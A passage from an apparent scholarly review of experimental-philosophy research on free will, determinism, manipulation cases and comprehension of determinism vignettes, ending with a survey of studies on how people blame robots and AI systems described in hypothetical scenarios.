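Sixty people is a small sample, and the failure of the first chain shows only that bypassing is not the whole explanation, while the hypothesis is that it is the main one. Björnsson's study of 109 people, which used the same comparison between universes, is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Only 23% of the effect of determinism on responsibility ran through the bypassing ratings, and even this figure assumes that judgments about bypassing influence judgments about responsibility. In the reverse analysis, practically all of the effect on bypassing ratings ran through responsibility.

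Rose and Nichols suggest that some people who think there is no free will in Universe A also say that decisions have no effect there because they think of decisions as inherently undetermined. On this conception, nobody in Universe A makes decisions, and agreeing that decisions have no effect is one way to say so. Rose and Nichols compare this to the claim that random processes have no effect on behaviour in a deterministic world, which sounds right because such a world contains no random processes.

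This would explain why people make bypassing judgments about human action and not about other things. In earlier studies, participants didn't think determinism makes volcanoes independent of the physical processes that precede them, stops programs from affecting what computers do, or stops emotions from affecting facial expressions. If people misunderstood determinism in general, they should have made the same mistake in these cases.

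Rose and Nichols then asked 95 people about one of three examples set in a deterministic world. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the obvious cause has no effect, and said whether events of the relevant kind happen in that world at all.

| Example | Average agreement that the cause has no effect | Said that such events happen |
|---|---|---|
| John decides to have French fries | 4.75 | 53% |
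| John adds 39 and 6 in his head | 3.50 | 88% |
| An earthquake makes a tree fall over | 2.00 | 100% |

People who denied that anyone makes decisions in this world were also more likely to say that thoughts and wants have no effect. In a follow-up with 103 people and more closely matched stories, John orders French fries from a menu and Mark tells a friend that French fries and a soda cost $6. On a scale from 1 to 6, people who read about John first gave an average rating of 3.94 to the statement that he had made a decision, while those who read about Mark first gave an average of 4.77 to the statement that he had added the prices.

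Rose and Nichols conclude that incompatibilism goes deeper than anyone had realised, because many people think that determinism threatens choice itself, not only free choice. At most a large minority think this, since just over half of the participants said that people in the deterministic world do make decisions, and John's average in the follow-up was above the midpoint of 3.5. The contrast with volcanoes and computers also does not rule out a misunderstanding, because people may understand determinism when they think about physical objects and misunderstand it only when they think about minds.

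### What people mean by "no effect"

Björnsson suspects that people who say decisions have "no effect" in Universe A often mean that decisions have no *independent* effect. Similarly, we might say that a member of parliament who always votes as her party tells her has no influence on legislation, although her vote counts as much as anyone else's. Someone who uses the words this way can understand determinism and still agree with the bypassing statements.

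To test this, he also asked people whether they agreed that when earlier events cause an action in Universe A, they typically do so through the agent's beliefs and wants, which then cause the action. Anyone who thinks that beliefs and wants have no effect on what people do should disagree. He dropped the bypassing statement about control, because philosophers disagree about whether determinism leaves us the kind of control that responsibility requires. A person could deny that we have control simply because she is an incompatibilist.

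In the first experiment, 155 people answered either the general question or the one about the arsonist. Bypassing and responsibility were still strongly correlated (−0.63), so the statement about control had not produced the original result. But 79% of participants agreed with a new statement that earlier events work through beliefs and wants. Those who agreed should have been less likely to accept the bypassing statements, but they were slightly more likely to (a correlation of 0.25). Most of the people who gave the lowest responsibility ratings gave the new statement the highest ratings. In two more experiments, with 109 and 136 people, the new statement did not correlate significantly with the bypassing statements, even when Björnsson reworded it to include the agent's decision as a step in the causal chain.

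Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which could hide a negative correlation. This tendency can't explain much here, because it would also have hidden the correlation between bypassing and responsibility.

A more serious problem is that the new statement doesn't rule out every misunderstanding. Murray and Nahmias also count it as bypassing when an agent would have done the same thing whatever she had thought, wanted or tried to do. Someone might believe that Jeremy robbed the bank because he wanted the money, but that he would have robbed it even if he hadn't, because it was bound to happen. This person would accept Björnsson's statement but misunderstand determinism, since in a deterministic world a different desire can lead to a different action. Björnsson has good evidence that most people don't think their desires have no effect on what they do, but this doesn't yet show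 that they understand determinism.

Björnsson's results are also hard for Rose and Nichols to explain. If people agreed with the bypassing statements because they thought nobody in Universe A has beliefs or makes decisions, they should have rejected a statement that mentions both. Björnsson also asked directly whether people in that universe have beliefs about their situation and make decisions based on them. Models in which these answers explained the bypassing ratings did not fit his data at all.

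### Responsibility as a judgment about what explains an event

Björnsson's own account comes from earlier work with Karl Persson. According to their explanation hypothesis, to hold someone responsible for an event is to see that person's motives as a significant part of the event's normal explanation. The motives must be of a kind that we can reasonably blame or praise people for, such as those that respond to reasons. When we blame someone, we think the event happened because they didn't care enough about what matters, or cared about the wrong things.

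We never mention all the causes when we explain something. If a house burns down, we say that lightning struck it and don't mention the oxygen in the air. Which cause we pick depends on our interests. A fire engineer may point to the missing lightning rod, and a politician to the underfunded fire brigade. They can agree about everything that happened and still give different explanations.

In daily life we explain what people do by what they want and care about. The description of Universe A suggests a different explanation, in which everything goes back to the beginning of the universe and a person's motives are only one link in a long chain. Readers who explain actions this way no longer see the motives as the significant explanation, so they deny responsibility. They also tend to agree that decisions have "no effect", because they are thinking of independent effects. The two answers are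 therefore correlated, although neither causes the other.

The arsonist case leads readers back to explaining an action by what the person wanted. The man's wish to be with his secretary helps us understand why he would set up a device in his basement in a way that the beginning of the universe doesn't. The general question describes no particular action, so nothing draws readers away from thinking about such distant causes.

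Björnsson predicted from this that people who already believe our universe is deterministic would find Universe A less striking, and so would be less likely to deny responsibility there. In his first experiment, these people gave average responsibility ratings of 3.95, compared with 2.92 for everyone else. In the other two experiments, too, the difference between the universes mattered less to them. But there were only 14 such people in the first experiment and few in the second, and Björnsson calls the figures from the second suggestive. Another explanation is that people who believe in determinism and still blame others have a motive for thinking that the two are compatible, which is how Clark and her colleagues explain their results with students.

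Björnsson did not measure which explanation participants had in mind, so his data can't show directly that a shift in explanation produces both answers, but the statistics that favour Rose and Nichols don't rule this out. Suppose it does, and responsibility ratings reflect the shift more accurately than bypassing ratings do. Controlling for responsibility ratings would then remove most of the effect on bypassing ratings, and it would look as if the judgment of responsibility came first.

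The explanation hypothesis doesn't settle who is right about determinism. An incompatibilist can accept it and argue that the longer view is correct. Björnsson thinks incompatibilism is probably a mistake, but a much subtler one than thinking that determinism stops our desires from affecting what we do.

### Fated actions

Murray and Nahmias doubt that people who deny responsibility under determinism are really incompatibilists. Feltz and Millan (2015), in *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions*, question whether people who affirm responsibility under determinism are really compatibilists. Compatibilists think an agent has to meet certain conditions to be free. Someone who would call an agent free under any conditions isn't applying a compatibilist standard, even if she gives the same answer as a compatibilist about Universe A.

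Feltz and Millan tested this with stories about fate. In a deterministic world, an event has to happen given what came before, whereas a fated event, as they use the word, has to happen whatever came before. In one of their stories, a book accurately records everyone's actions lifetimes before they happen. John decides to kill his wife so that he can marry his lover. Because the killing is in the book, he cannot avoid doing it, whatever he thinks, wants or plans.

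In Feltz and Millan's five studies, people generally distinguished fate from determinism and were less willing to hold fated agents responsible. But in each study, between 30% and 50% of participants still called the fated agent free and responsible, and these participants also gave much stronger compatibilist answers about determinism. Feltz and Millan conclude that many apparent compatibilists believe in "free will no matter what".

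Andow and Cova reply that a compatibilist can reasonably blame John. The book makes the killing unavoidable, but he may still have done it because he wanted to marry his lover. They compare his case to a type of thought experiment that goes back to Frankfurt. Neuroscientists have implanted a device in the brain of Mr. Jones, a security guard. If he doesn't decide by himself to steal a car at midnight, the device will make him decide to. He decides by himself, so the device makes no difference. Most people say that Jones stole the car of his own free will, while accepting that he couldn't have done otherwise, and many compatibilist philosophers agree.

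These philosophers require only that the agent's own reasons produce the action, which is a much weaker requirement than that he be its ultimate source. Andow and Cova suggest that many ordinary people apply the same standard, and that those who blame John imagine him acting for his own reasons.

In their first study, 89 people read about both John and the arsonist in Universe A. Combined ratings of freedom and responsibility averaged 3.27 out of 7 for John and 4.62 for the arsonist. Only 9% of participants agreed that John's mental states were bypassed and still held him free and responsible. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if people adjust their bypassing ratings to fit their verdict on responsibility, as Rose and Nichols believe, hardly anyone will give that combination of answers, whatever standard they apply.

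The second study depends less on the bypassing ratings. In a new version, the book's magic forces people to act against their will, and deep down John doesn't want to kill his wife. Of the 86 people who read it, at most 14% held him free and responsible. Few people, then, see agents as having free will under all circumstances. But the new version adds force and a conflict with John's deep self, and either might lead people to excuse him without thinking about bypassing. The study therefore supports Andow and Cova's negative claim better than their positive claim about what people require for free will.

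### From determinism back to manipulation

The bypassing hypothesis is right that people have a good reason to excuse an agent if they think his beliefs and desires had nothing to do with what he did. Both compatibilists and incompatibilists would agree. Some readers of determinism stories probably do think this, especially when the text describes people as brains. But it is unlikely to be the main reason why people deny responsibility in Universe A, since so many of those who deny it accept that earlier events affect what the agent does through his beliefs and desires.

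Even if the bypassing hypothesis is right that people misunderstand determinism, that misunderstanding wouldn't explain why they excuse the victims of manipulation. In Murray and Lombrozo's story, the drug bypasses the businessman's reasoning but not his desire to kill. Readers who excuse him because his reasoning was bypassed have understood the story correctly, so the large effect of the drug is not evidence that people misunderstand determinism.

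The hypothesis would also leave most of Pereboom's argument intact, because the argument starts from Case 1 rather than Case 4. If people who excuse Plum in Case 4 have misunderstood determinism, their verdict gives no extra support to Pereboom's conclusion, but his premises are unaffected.

People might also misread manipulation stories and picture the victim as a puppet whose own wishes have no effect. Sripada tried to prevent this by telling readers that Bill was not a robot, but neither he nor Björnsson asked whether Bill's beliefs and desires affected the killing. A new study could put that question to readers of Bill's story, along with Björnsson's statement about earlier events working through beliefs and wants.

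Nahmias and his colleagues warned in 2006 against using manipulators to illustrate determinism, because people may object to the manipulation itself. They proposed putting the same manipulator in an indeterministic world. If people excuse his victim just as readily there, they can't be reacting to determinism.

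## Whether respondents understand the cases and agree about them

That comparison would work only if readers noticed whether a story is deterministic and understood what follows if it is. The usual comprehension question only repeats a sentence from the story, such as whether earlier events completely cause everything in Universe A. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, found that only about one participant in twenty got such a question wrong. When they asked about the implications of determinism, most participants went wrong somewhere. (Samuel Murray, one of these researchers, is not the Dylan Murray who worked with Nahmias and Lombrozo.)

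### Three misreadings of determinism

They looked for three mistakes. The first, described by the bypassing hypothesis, is to think that determinism bypasses people's mental states. The second is fatalism, the idea that Jeremy will rob the bank whatever happened before and whatever he tries to do. The third is what they call intrusion. Many people believe that human decisions are undetermined, and they may carry this belief into the story, thinking that Jeremy could have decided differently even with exactly the same past and laws of nature. Compatibilists have used bypassing and fatalism to explain away incompatibilist answers, while incompatibilists have used intrusion to explain away compatibilist ones.

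One of their two preregistered studies gave 292 participants Universes A and B, and the other used the supercomputer that predicts Jeremy's robbery. Each participant rated four statements about one of the mistakes. *Do People Understand Determinism?*, by Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, reports another preregistered study, in which 556 people each read one of seven standard stories and rated two statements about each of the three mistakes. The table counts people whose average rating was on the agreeing side of the midpoint.

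| Misreading | Example of a statement | Universe A | Supercomputer | Seven stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing of mental states | It is not up to Jeremy whether he robs the bank | 91% | 43% | 69% |
| Fatalism | Jeremy will rob the bank no matter what | 90% | 67% | 82% |
| Intrusion | Jeremy had a slight chance of choosing otherwise, given the same past and laws | 57% | 71% | 55% |

In the first two studies together, 81% of participants (475 of 585) agreed with at least one mistaken statement, and 70% made a mistake by the averaging method. The researchers report a supercomputer sample of 272, but their counts add up to 295, the number who finished the survey. The percentages may therefore include 23 people who should have been left out, too few to change the overall result. In the study of seven stories, 34% made all three mistakes and only 16 people, fewer than 3%, made none.

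These rates are probably too high, because some of the statements are not clearly false. An incompatibilist who understands determinism may agree that it is not up to Jeremy whether he robs the bank. Murray and colleagues reply that people who agreed with this also tended to agree that Jeremy's wants and beliefs have no effect on what he does. But Björnsson's experiments suggest that many people who accept such statements mean only that wants and beliefs have no *independent* effect, so the correlation doesn't show that these people are confused. It is also natural to say that Jeremy will rob the bank "no matter what" when the story describes the prediction as certain.

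Intrusion is harder to explain away. Compatibilists can say that Jeremy could have acted differently if he had wanted to, but they don't think he could have done so given the same past and laws. Some participants may have meant only that nobody in the story could be sure what Jeremy would do. Murray and colleagues doubt this, because 36% of participants agreed with both the bypassing and the intrusion statements, and it would be odd to say that the choice seemed to Jeremy to be open but not up to him.

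### Leaving out the people who misread

People's verdicts varied with their mistakes. In the study of seven stories, fatalism made no detectable difference to the ratings, but bypassing and intrusion did:

| Mistakes made | Average for free will (1 to 7) | Average for responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bypassing nor intrusion | 4.16 | 5.39 |
| Bypassing only | 2.69 | 3.61 |
| Intrusion only | 5.26 | 5.64 |
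| Both | 5.31 | 5.38 |

People who read chance into the story thought that its characters could be free and responsible, whether or not they also made the bypassing mistake. Those who made neither mistake were undecided about free will but clearly accepted responsibility. So the participants who understood determinism best sounded like compatibilists about responsibility, which is what matters for the manipulation argument. But subtracting the other groups from the total leaves only about 70 such participants, and only 16 of those clearly avoided fatalism as well.

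An earlier and larger study suggests the opposite. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues gave 1,296 people versions of the supercomputer story and the story of the replaying universe, some about a human and others about a robot. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the character was to do something other than what the computer predicted or what happened in every replay. The correct answer is 0, but half of those who read about a particular action gave a higher number. Among people who read about a human and answered 0, 39% said that he was free, a much smaller share than in the original studies by Nahmias and colleagues.

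Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves likewise report largely incompatibilist answers in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*. They drew participants' attention to the difference between being able to act otherwise if the past had been different and being able to act otherwise given the actual past.

The 39% is hard to interpret, though, because the misreading may follow from the verdict. In the mediation analyses by Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, judgments of free will explained why people gave the human a greater chance of acting differently than they gave the robot, but the analyses did not support the reverse explanation. Suppose people first decide that Jeremy is free and then infer that he might have done something else. Excluding everyone who gave him a chance of acting differently would then remove people because of their verdict, and the remaining sample would look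 incompatibilist whatever its members understood. The same problem affects any exclusion question whose answers depend on what people already think about freedom.

### Can vignettes reach the question?

Murray and colleagues conclude that the vignette method itself is at fault. They call their argument the tracking problem. In outline, it runs:

1. Judgments about a deterministic story bear on compatibilism only if they respond to the determinism in the story.
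2. People can respond to determinism only if they grasp the concept.
3. Anyone who grasps the concept can draw the central inferences from it.
4. Participants cannot draw these inferences.
5. Therefore their judgments do not bear on compatibilism.

One might reject the third step by citing the philosopher Tyler Burge, who argued that a man can have the concept of arthritis and still be wrong about where in the body it occurs, because he belongs to a community that uses the word correctly. Murray and colleagues answer that determinism is an academic subject and has no such community. We also can't learn about determinism by looking, since a deterministic world would look like an undetermined one.

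Murray and colleagues also do not expect better wording to help, because seven quite different descriptions all produced many mistakes. Researchers could instead ask people to explain free will in their own words. Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle did this and found that the answers contained no assumptions about indeterminism. Murray and colleagues think this is a good way to study ordinary ideas of agency, but it cannot show whether people think free will is compatible with something they never mention.

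The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the disputed statements and treats what people failed to infer from a single paragraph as something they cannot infer. Philosophy students also start without the concept, and many learn it. An experimenter could teach participants the concept with examples and corrections until they answered reliably, and then ask about Jeremy. The lesson might push them towards one view, but the experimenter could check this by having compatibilists and incompatibilists each write a version.

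Most manipulation experiments are less prone to this problem. Readers of Murray and Lombrozo's story have to understand what a mind-altering pill does, which takes no training in philosophy. Determinism matters more in Pereboom's Case 4, in the stories where the past and the laws of nature fix what Katie does, and in Feltz's versions of the four cases.

Intrusion could affect manipulation stories too. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues describe six earlier studies in which readers assumed that chance played a part in stories about neuroscientists who predict a person's decisions perfectly. If readers of Bill's story likewise assume that he could have resisted Dr. Z's influence at the last moment, they will blame him more than they would the man Pereboom has in mind. The fairly high ratings of manipulated agents would then be weaker evidence against Pereboom than they seem.

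### Knobe's reply

Joshua Knobe, who devised Universe A with Nichols, thinks the strange answers reveal how people see human agency. In a May 2025 post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, he compares them to the answers of people who say in a survey that abortion sends the soul of the fetus to hell. He argues that even a researcher who thought this badly wrong should not keep rewording the survey to make people stop saying it, because it is what they believe.

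Knobe relies on the pattern of the answers. He points to the contrast with computers, which Rose and Nichols also discuss, and to a contrast between kinds of action. People think that someone in a deterministic universe could crave ice cream, give in and buy some, but they don't think she could resist the craving. He infers that people think determinism would destroy an ordinary human capacity, which is a more extreme incompatibilism than most philosophers hold.

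Samuel Murray objected in the comments that many participants contradict themselves. They agree that a man will act as he does no matter what and that it makes no sense to say he made his own choice, but they also agree that there was a slight chance he could have chosen otherwise. Murray concluded that there is no ordinary view of determinism to discover. Knobe replied that people have both an incompatibilist intuition and a compatibilist one, and that the experiments correctly measure the conflict between them. He said that philosophers feel the same conflict but spend decades trying to resolve it.

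By the end of their exchange, Murray and Knobe had narrowed their disagreement to whether ordinary people have a concept of determinism. Murray contrasted happiness, which people clearly have a concept of, with nuclear fission, which they may not. He conceded that contradictory answers alone don't settle the matter, since people can contradict themselves about things they do have a concept of. Knobe said he was open to either possibility.

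The ice cream result favours Knobe to some extent, because people who were confused would have no obvious reason to treat giving in and resisting differently. But it may reflect only what people think about willpower. Someone who regards resisting temptation as a way of overcoming causes will say that it cannot happen where causes determine everything, even if she has never thought about determinism. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help distinguish conflicting intuitions from guesses. If each person has two conflicting intuitions, the same contradictions should reappear, whereas people who are guessing should change their answers more or less at random.

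### Personality and culture

Even people who understand a story may judge it differently. In 2009, Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely reported that extraverts were more likely than introverts to say that a determined agent is free and responsible. In *Diversity and Disagreement* (2024), they combined the available studies and estimated that extraversion accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's judgments. Extraversion is therefore a weak predictor of someone's answer, but it shouldn't predict the answer at all if the answer depends only on the case.

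Feltz found a similar connection in his experiment with Pereboom's four cases. People with high emotional stability tended to judge manipulated agents freer and more responsible than people with low emotional stability did. Pereboom needs fair-minded readers to find Plum blameless in Case 1, and emotional stability does not make a reader more or less fair-minded.

Most of this research surveyed Americans. Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. Some read about the arsonist in a deterministic universe. The others read about Martin, who decides to kill a friend who is having an affair with Martin's wife. Like the security guard Jones, Martin has a device in his brain that scientists would have used if he had decided otherwise. Neither Martin nor the arsonist could have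 done otherwise, but only the arsonist's decision was determined from the beginning of the universe.

About 31% of respondents who read about the arsonist failed a comprehension question, compared with one in eight of those who read about Martin. Among those who passed, 47% said that the arsonist acted freely, and over 80% said that Martin did. Average blame was 4.67 out of 7 for the arsonist and 5.90 for Martin. Respondents were therefore willing to blame the arsonist even though they doubted that he acted freely or had control.

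Participants in the Americas, Europe and the Middle East generally judged Martin freer and more blameworthy than the arsonist. Those in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia assigned the two men about the same blame and punishment. Hannikainen and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that people in East Asia explain behaviour more often by a person's situation and less often by his character. Someone who attributes both killings to outside pressures will see little difference between the killers.

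That would fit Björnsson's view that judgments of responsibility depend on how we explain an action. But Asian participants blamed the arsonist more than Europeans and Middle Easterners did, which we would not expect if they thought outside pressures had driven him to it. The stories also differ in length and in the killers' motives, so the contrast between them may not come from determinism. Because the scientists never interfere with Martin, we can't tell from his story how people in these countries would judge a man whose desires someone had implanted.

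Cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first answer, predicted judgments better than extraversion did. Participants solved three puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes (5 minutes, not 100). Those who solved more puzzles were less inclined to say that the arsonist acted freely (a correlation of −0.16) or to blame him (−0.12). The pattern was reversed among participants who had wrongly taken his universe to be undetermined, so more reflective people seem to have responded to determinism itself. The correlations are small, but incompatibilists can fairly say that more reflective people slightly favor their view. Extraversion's correlations with judgments of freedom and control were only 0.09 and 0.11, and Hannikainen and colleagues found no reliable connection between extraversion and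 blame.

### Whether experts judge better

Philosophers can reply to these findings with the expertise defence. We don't settle questions about chess by polling beginners, because grandmasters see things that beginners miss. If training in philosophy similarly improves judgments about cases, confusion and bias among survey participants are no reason to distrust philosophers' intuitions.

Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, tested this defence. They gave German participants a personality questionnaire, a story about determinism and a ten-question test of knowledge about the free will debate. Each wrong answer lost a point, so guessing did not help. People who knew more gave more incompatibilist answers, and knowledge accounted for 9% of the variation in answers. Warmth, a component of extraversion, accounted for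 about another 5%. Feltz and Cokely find the effect of warmth roughly as large as the effect among people without training, with no sign that knowledge reduced it. They also cite a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order of moral cases affected the judgments of professional philosophers, including specialists in ethics, about as much as those of everyone else.

Regina Rini has defended philosophers against results of this kind. She argues that philosophers who answer surveys may not be real experts, may not pay much attention, or may have deliberately formed no opinion about the cases. She adds that philosophers could learn about a bias and allow for it. Feltz and Cokely reply that their knowledge test identifies real experts, who have good reason to be interested in questions about their own subject.

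The test supports less than Feltz and Cokely claim. It asks, for instance, whether Schopenhauer believed in free will, and a person can know such facts without being good at judging cases. The 44 philosophy graduate students who took it averaged 2.9 out of 10, which means few of them were specialists. A small sample can also easily miss a moderate reduction in bias. Feltz and Cokely are more convincing when they doubt that philosophy offers the kind of learning environment that produces expert intuition. A chess player who misjudges a position loses the game, but a philosopher who misjudges Plum's case gets no similar feedback.

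Philosophers know what determinism implies, and if the comprehension studies are even roughly right, most survey participants don't. This advantage helps philosophers understand the story, but it doesn't necessarily make their verdict on it better. Compatibilist and incompatibilist philosophers who understand determinism equally well still disagree about Case 4.

### How well the results replicate

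Florian Cova led a project in which 20 research teams in eight countries repeated 40 experimental philosophy studies published between 2003 and 2015. The teams replicated about 70% of the results, according to *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2021), which calls this rate relatively high.

The project's sample included studies of free will. In FORRT's online record of replications, the entry on *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism* lists the experiment about the Ertans as successfully replicated. The entry on *Folk Intuitions on Free Will* lists a study by Nichols as successfully replicated too, but with an effect size of 0.44, down from 0.75 in the original. The teams also repeated Rose and Nichols's study of bypassing. None of these three studies is about manipulation, and the experiments by Murray and Lombrozo and by Latham and Tierney came too late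 for the project.

The results for one of the two best-known determinism stories have held up better than those for the other. In Murray and colleagues' study of seven stories, 86% of those who read the supercomputer story accepted moral responsibility, close to the original 83%. But 51% said that people in Universe A can be morally responsible, compared with 14% of Nichols and Knobe's students. The new question left out the word "fully", so this was not an exact replication. Still, Knobe's reply starts from the overwhelming majority who denied responsibility in the original study, and that majority may depend on the word "fully" or on who takes part.

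Björnsson's study of Bill is the closest thing to a replication for manipulation, and it confirmed that Dr. Z's influence lowers judgments of responsibility. Results about blind causes are less settled. Rerunning Feltz's tumour story and Björnsson's infection story with the same questions would show whether their results differ because of the illness or the samples.

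## Experiments on blaming robots and AI systems

Researchers also use vignettes to study how people blame machines. Some experimenters keep the act the same and vary whether a human or a machine performs it. Others always use a machine and vary only how the story describes it. Participants don't need to understand determinism to follow these stories, but they do have to imagine a system, and what they imagine has probably changed. The best-known experiments from before 2025 are about robots, drones and self-driving cars, which few participants can have dealt with. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost half of American adults had used a generative AI chatbot by June 2026. The older results are therefore best read as evidence of how people judged machines they had to imagine.

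### The same act by a human or a machine

Many philosophers have thought it absurd to blame a machine, just as it makes no sense to resent a traffic jam for making you late. Robert Sparrow wrote in 2007 that we "typically baulk" at the idea that AI systems could be morally responsible.

Several early experiments on blaming robots used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill a group of people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz found that participants blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for failing to save the larger number, but blamed less human-looking machines more. So blame does not simply rise with human likeness. People may expect a machine to save more people and blame it when it doesn't.

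Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked whether people blame machines because they ascribe guilty states of mind to them. Each of their 513 participants read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". The versions also differ in whether Jarvis knows about the pollution and whether it hurts anyone. In the harmful versions, a dry season follows and many people fall seriously ill. In the others, heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is hurt.

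Participants judged the act about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot performed it. Blame depended mainly on whether Jarvis knew the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the kind of agent for only about 4%. The robot received somewhat less blame than the human and the company in three of the four situations, but blame for a robot that knew about the pollution was still above the midpoint. Participants also ascribed roughly as much knowledge to the robot as to the other two. Average agreement that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the groundwater, however, was below the midpoint for all three, even when Jarvis knew it would happen.

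Stuart and Kneer conclude that people blame a machine about as much as a human because they see the same guilty mind in both. The ratings are weaker evidence that people see a guilty mind in the machine than they appear, because the story states that the robot, Jarvis, knows about the pollution. Anyone who read it carefully would agree that he knew. The ratings therefore show that people will accept a story about a robot that knows something, but not that they would ascribe knowledge to a real machine after watching what it does.

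The researchers were surprised that participants blamed the knowing robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did (p = .047). Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want a human who can answer for the harm, so they play down the machine's guilt. But the effect was barely significant, and the matching drop for the ignorant robot fell just short of significance. The effect also failed to reappear when Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), told 347 people about a robot on the same farm. Whether anyone fell ill made no significant difference to how much participants blamed that robot (p = .418). It knew only of a 20% risk of pollution, which might explain the difference, but for now the effect is doubtful.

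*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) found a larger gap between human and machine when it compared a human pilot with a robot pilot in the United States, Japan and Germany. People in all three countries judged the act about equally wrong for both pilots, but they held the human more responsible. The gap was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Even so, the robot's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint overall, contrary to Sparrow's expectation that people would baulk at holding a machine responsible.

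### How the description changes blame

If people blame machines because they attribute minds to them, they should blame a machine more if it has a richer mind. Kneer and Stuart tested this with three versions of the farm robot. The simplest has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. The middle version has those two concepts too, can converse, and forms hypotheses about what people think and feel. The most advanced also has something like emotions, since it learns "distress" by association with a low battery or an overheating motor.

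Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less inclined to say that it knew it was putting people's health at risk. Adding emotions made no further difference. Kneer and Stuart infer that people begin to blame a machine once it understands other minds. But the simplest robot differs from the middle one in several ways, including that it has no concept of human health and so can't know that it is endangering anyone's health. Participants may have excused it for ignorance, as they would excuse a person, without considering how much of a mind it had.

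Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, made a much smaller change. Their participants read about accidents in factories, hospitals and other places. In one story, a worker repairing a conveyor belt is impaled in the shoulder by a metal rod that a machine is moving along the production line. The story called the machine "an autonomous fabrication robot" half of the time and "a fabrication machine" the other half. Nothing else differed, and the stories didn't mention any choice by the machine. The 145 participants in the first experiment and the 143 in the second each judged eight accidents. They attributed more "agency" (capacities such as planning and self-control) to the machine, and blamed it more, when it was described as autonomous.

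*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023) describes an older experiment by Kim and Hinds that had a similar result. People gave a robot that behaved autonomously more blame or credit for a task than one that did not, even when the autonomous behaviour had not contributed to the task.

In their mediation analysis, Dawtry and Callan assumed that perceived agency causes blame. They did not test the reverse order, because they saw no reason why anyone would blame a robot more than a machine without first crediting it with more agency. The same kind of assumption failed to settle the disputes about Bill and about determinism, so their third experiment, which varied the robot's capacities directly, is more useful. The 282 participants read about an armed military robot that killed a girl during a raid. The robot had either basic or advanced sensors, navigation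 and target tracking. Participants blamed the advanced robot more, but it also operated with less human oversight, so they may have blamed it more because people had less control over it, rather than because it seemed to have more of a mind.

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo instead gave the machine a personality. Joo used stories based on real incidents and collected the data in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In the second of three studies, 163 people read about an AI that put hospital administrators ahead of front-line doctors for vaccines, or one that censored important news. In one version, the AI was just a program. In the other, it was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Participants blamed Tay more than the program.

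The table shows how much each change in description raised ratings of the machine's mind and ratings of blame, all on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Change in the description | Rise in mind rating | Rise in blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawtry and Callan, first | "Autonomous robot" instead of "machine" | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Dawtry and Callan, second | The same | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Dawtry and Callan, third | More advanced capacities and less oversight | 1.09 | 0.58 |
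| Joo, second | A name, a body, hobbies and a dog | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Blame rose every time, but always by less than a point. The descriptions also did not persuade people that the machine had a mind. Tay's average mind rating was 3.03, still below the midpoint, and Joo's participants were only slightly less sure that the machine had no mind.

Joo also tested whether attributing a mind to an AI reduces the blame placed on humans. In the first study (180 people) and the third (101 people), participants divided 100% of the responsibility between the AI and various humans. A more mind-like AI received a larger share and the company a smaller one, but with a fixed total, any increase for the AI had to reduce someone else's share. When participants rated each party separately in the second study, no other party's blame fell significantly. In the third study, both results were significant on one-sided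 tests (p = .04 and .045) but would not be on the usual two-sided test. Joo's evidence that mind attribution increases blame for an AI is reasonably good, but the evidence that it reduces blame for humans is weak.

More recent work suggests that a story's wording can even reverse the direction of a result. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (*Scientific Reports*, February 2025) describes seven experiments in which a robot or a human does something with good or bad consequences. Some of the stories contained mentalistic descriptions, which ascribe mental states to the agent. With these descriptions, people held both the robot and the human more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. They also thought the human had acted more intentionally when the consequences were bad, but made no such distinction for the robot.

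The researchers then removed the wording about mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, and the pattern reversed. People now saw more intention behind good consequences than bad ones, and gave more praise for the good than blame for the bad, for both robots and humans. The researchers suggest that people default to a charitable explanation when a story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind.

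Because the wording of the story and the question changed together, it isn't clear which of them reversed the responsibility ratings. The change in the intention ratings more likely came from the story, since the question the researchers clarified was about responsibility. If so, this is a problem for earlier studies, because a story that says "Jarvis knows this" already attributes to Jarvis the guilty mind that the experimenter then measures. People who read news reports about AI systems usually aren't told what the system knows, or are told only through a journalist's choice of verb.

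### Consciousness and free will

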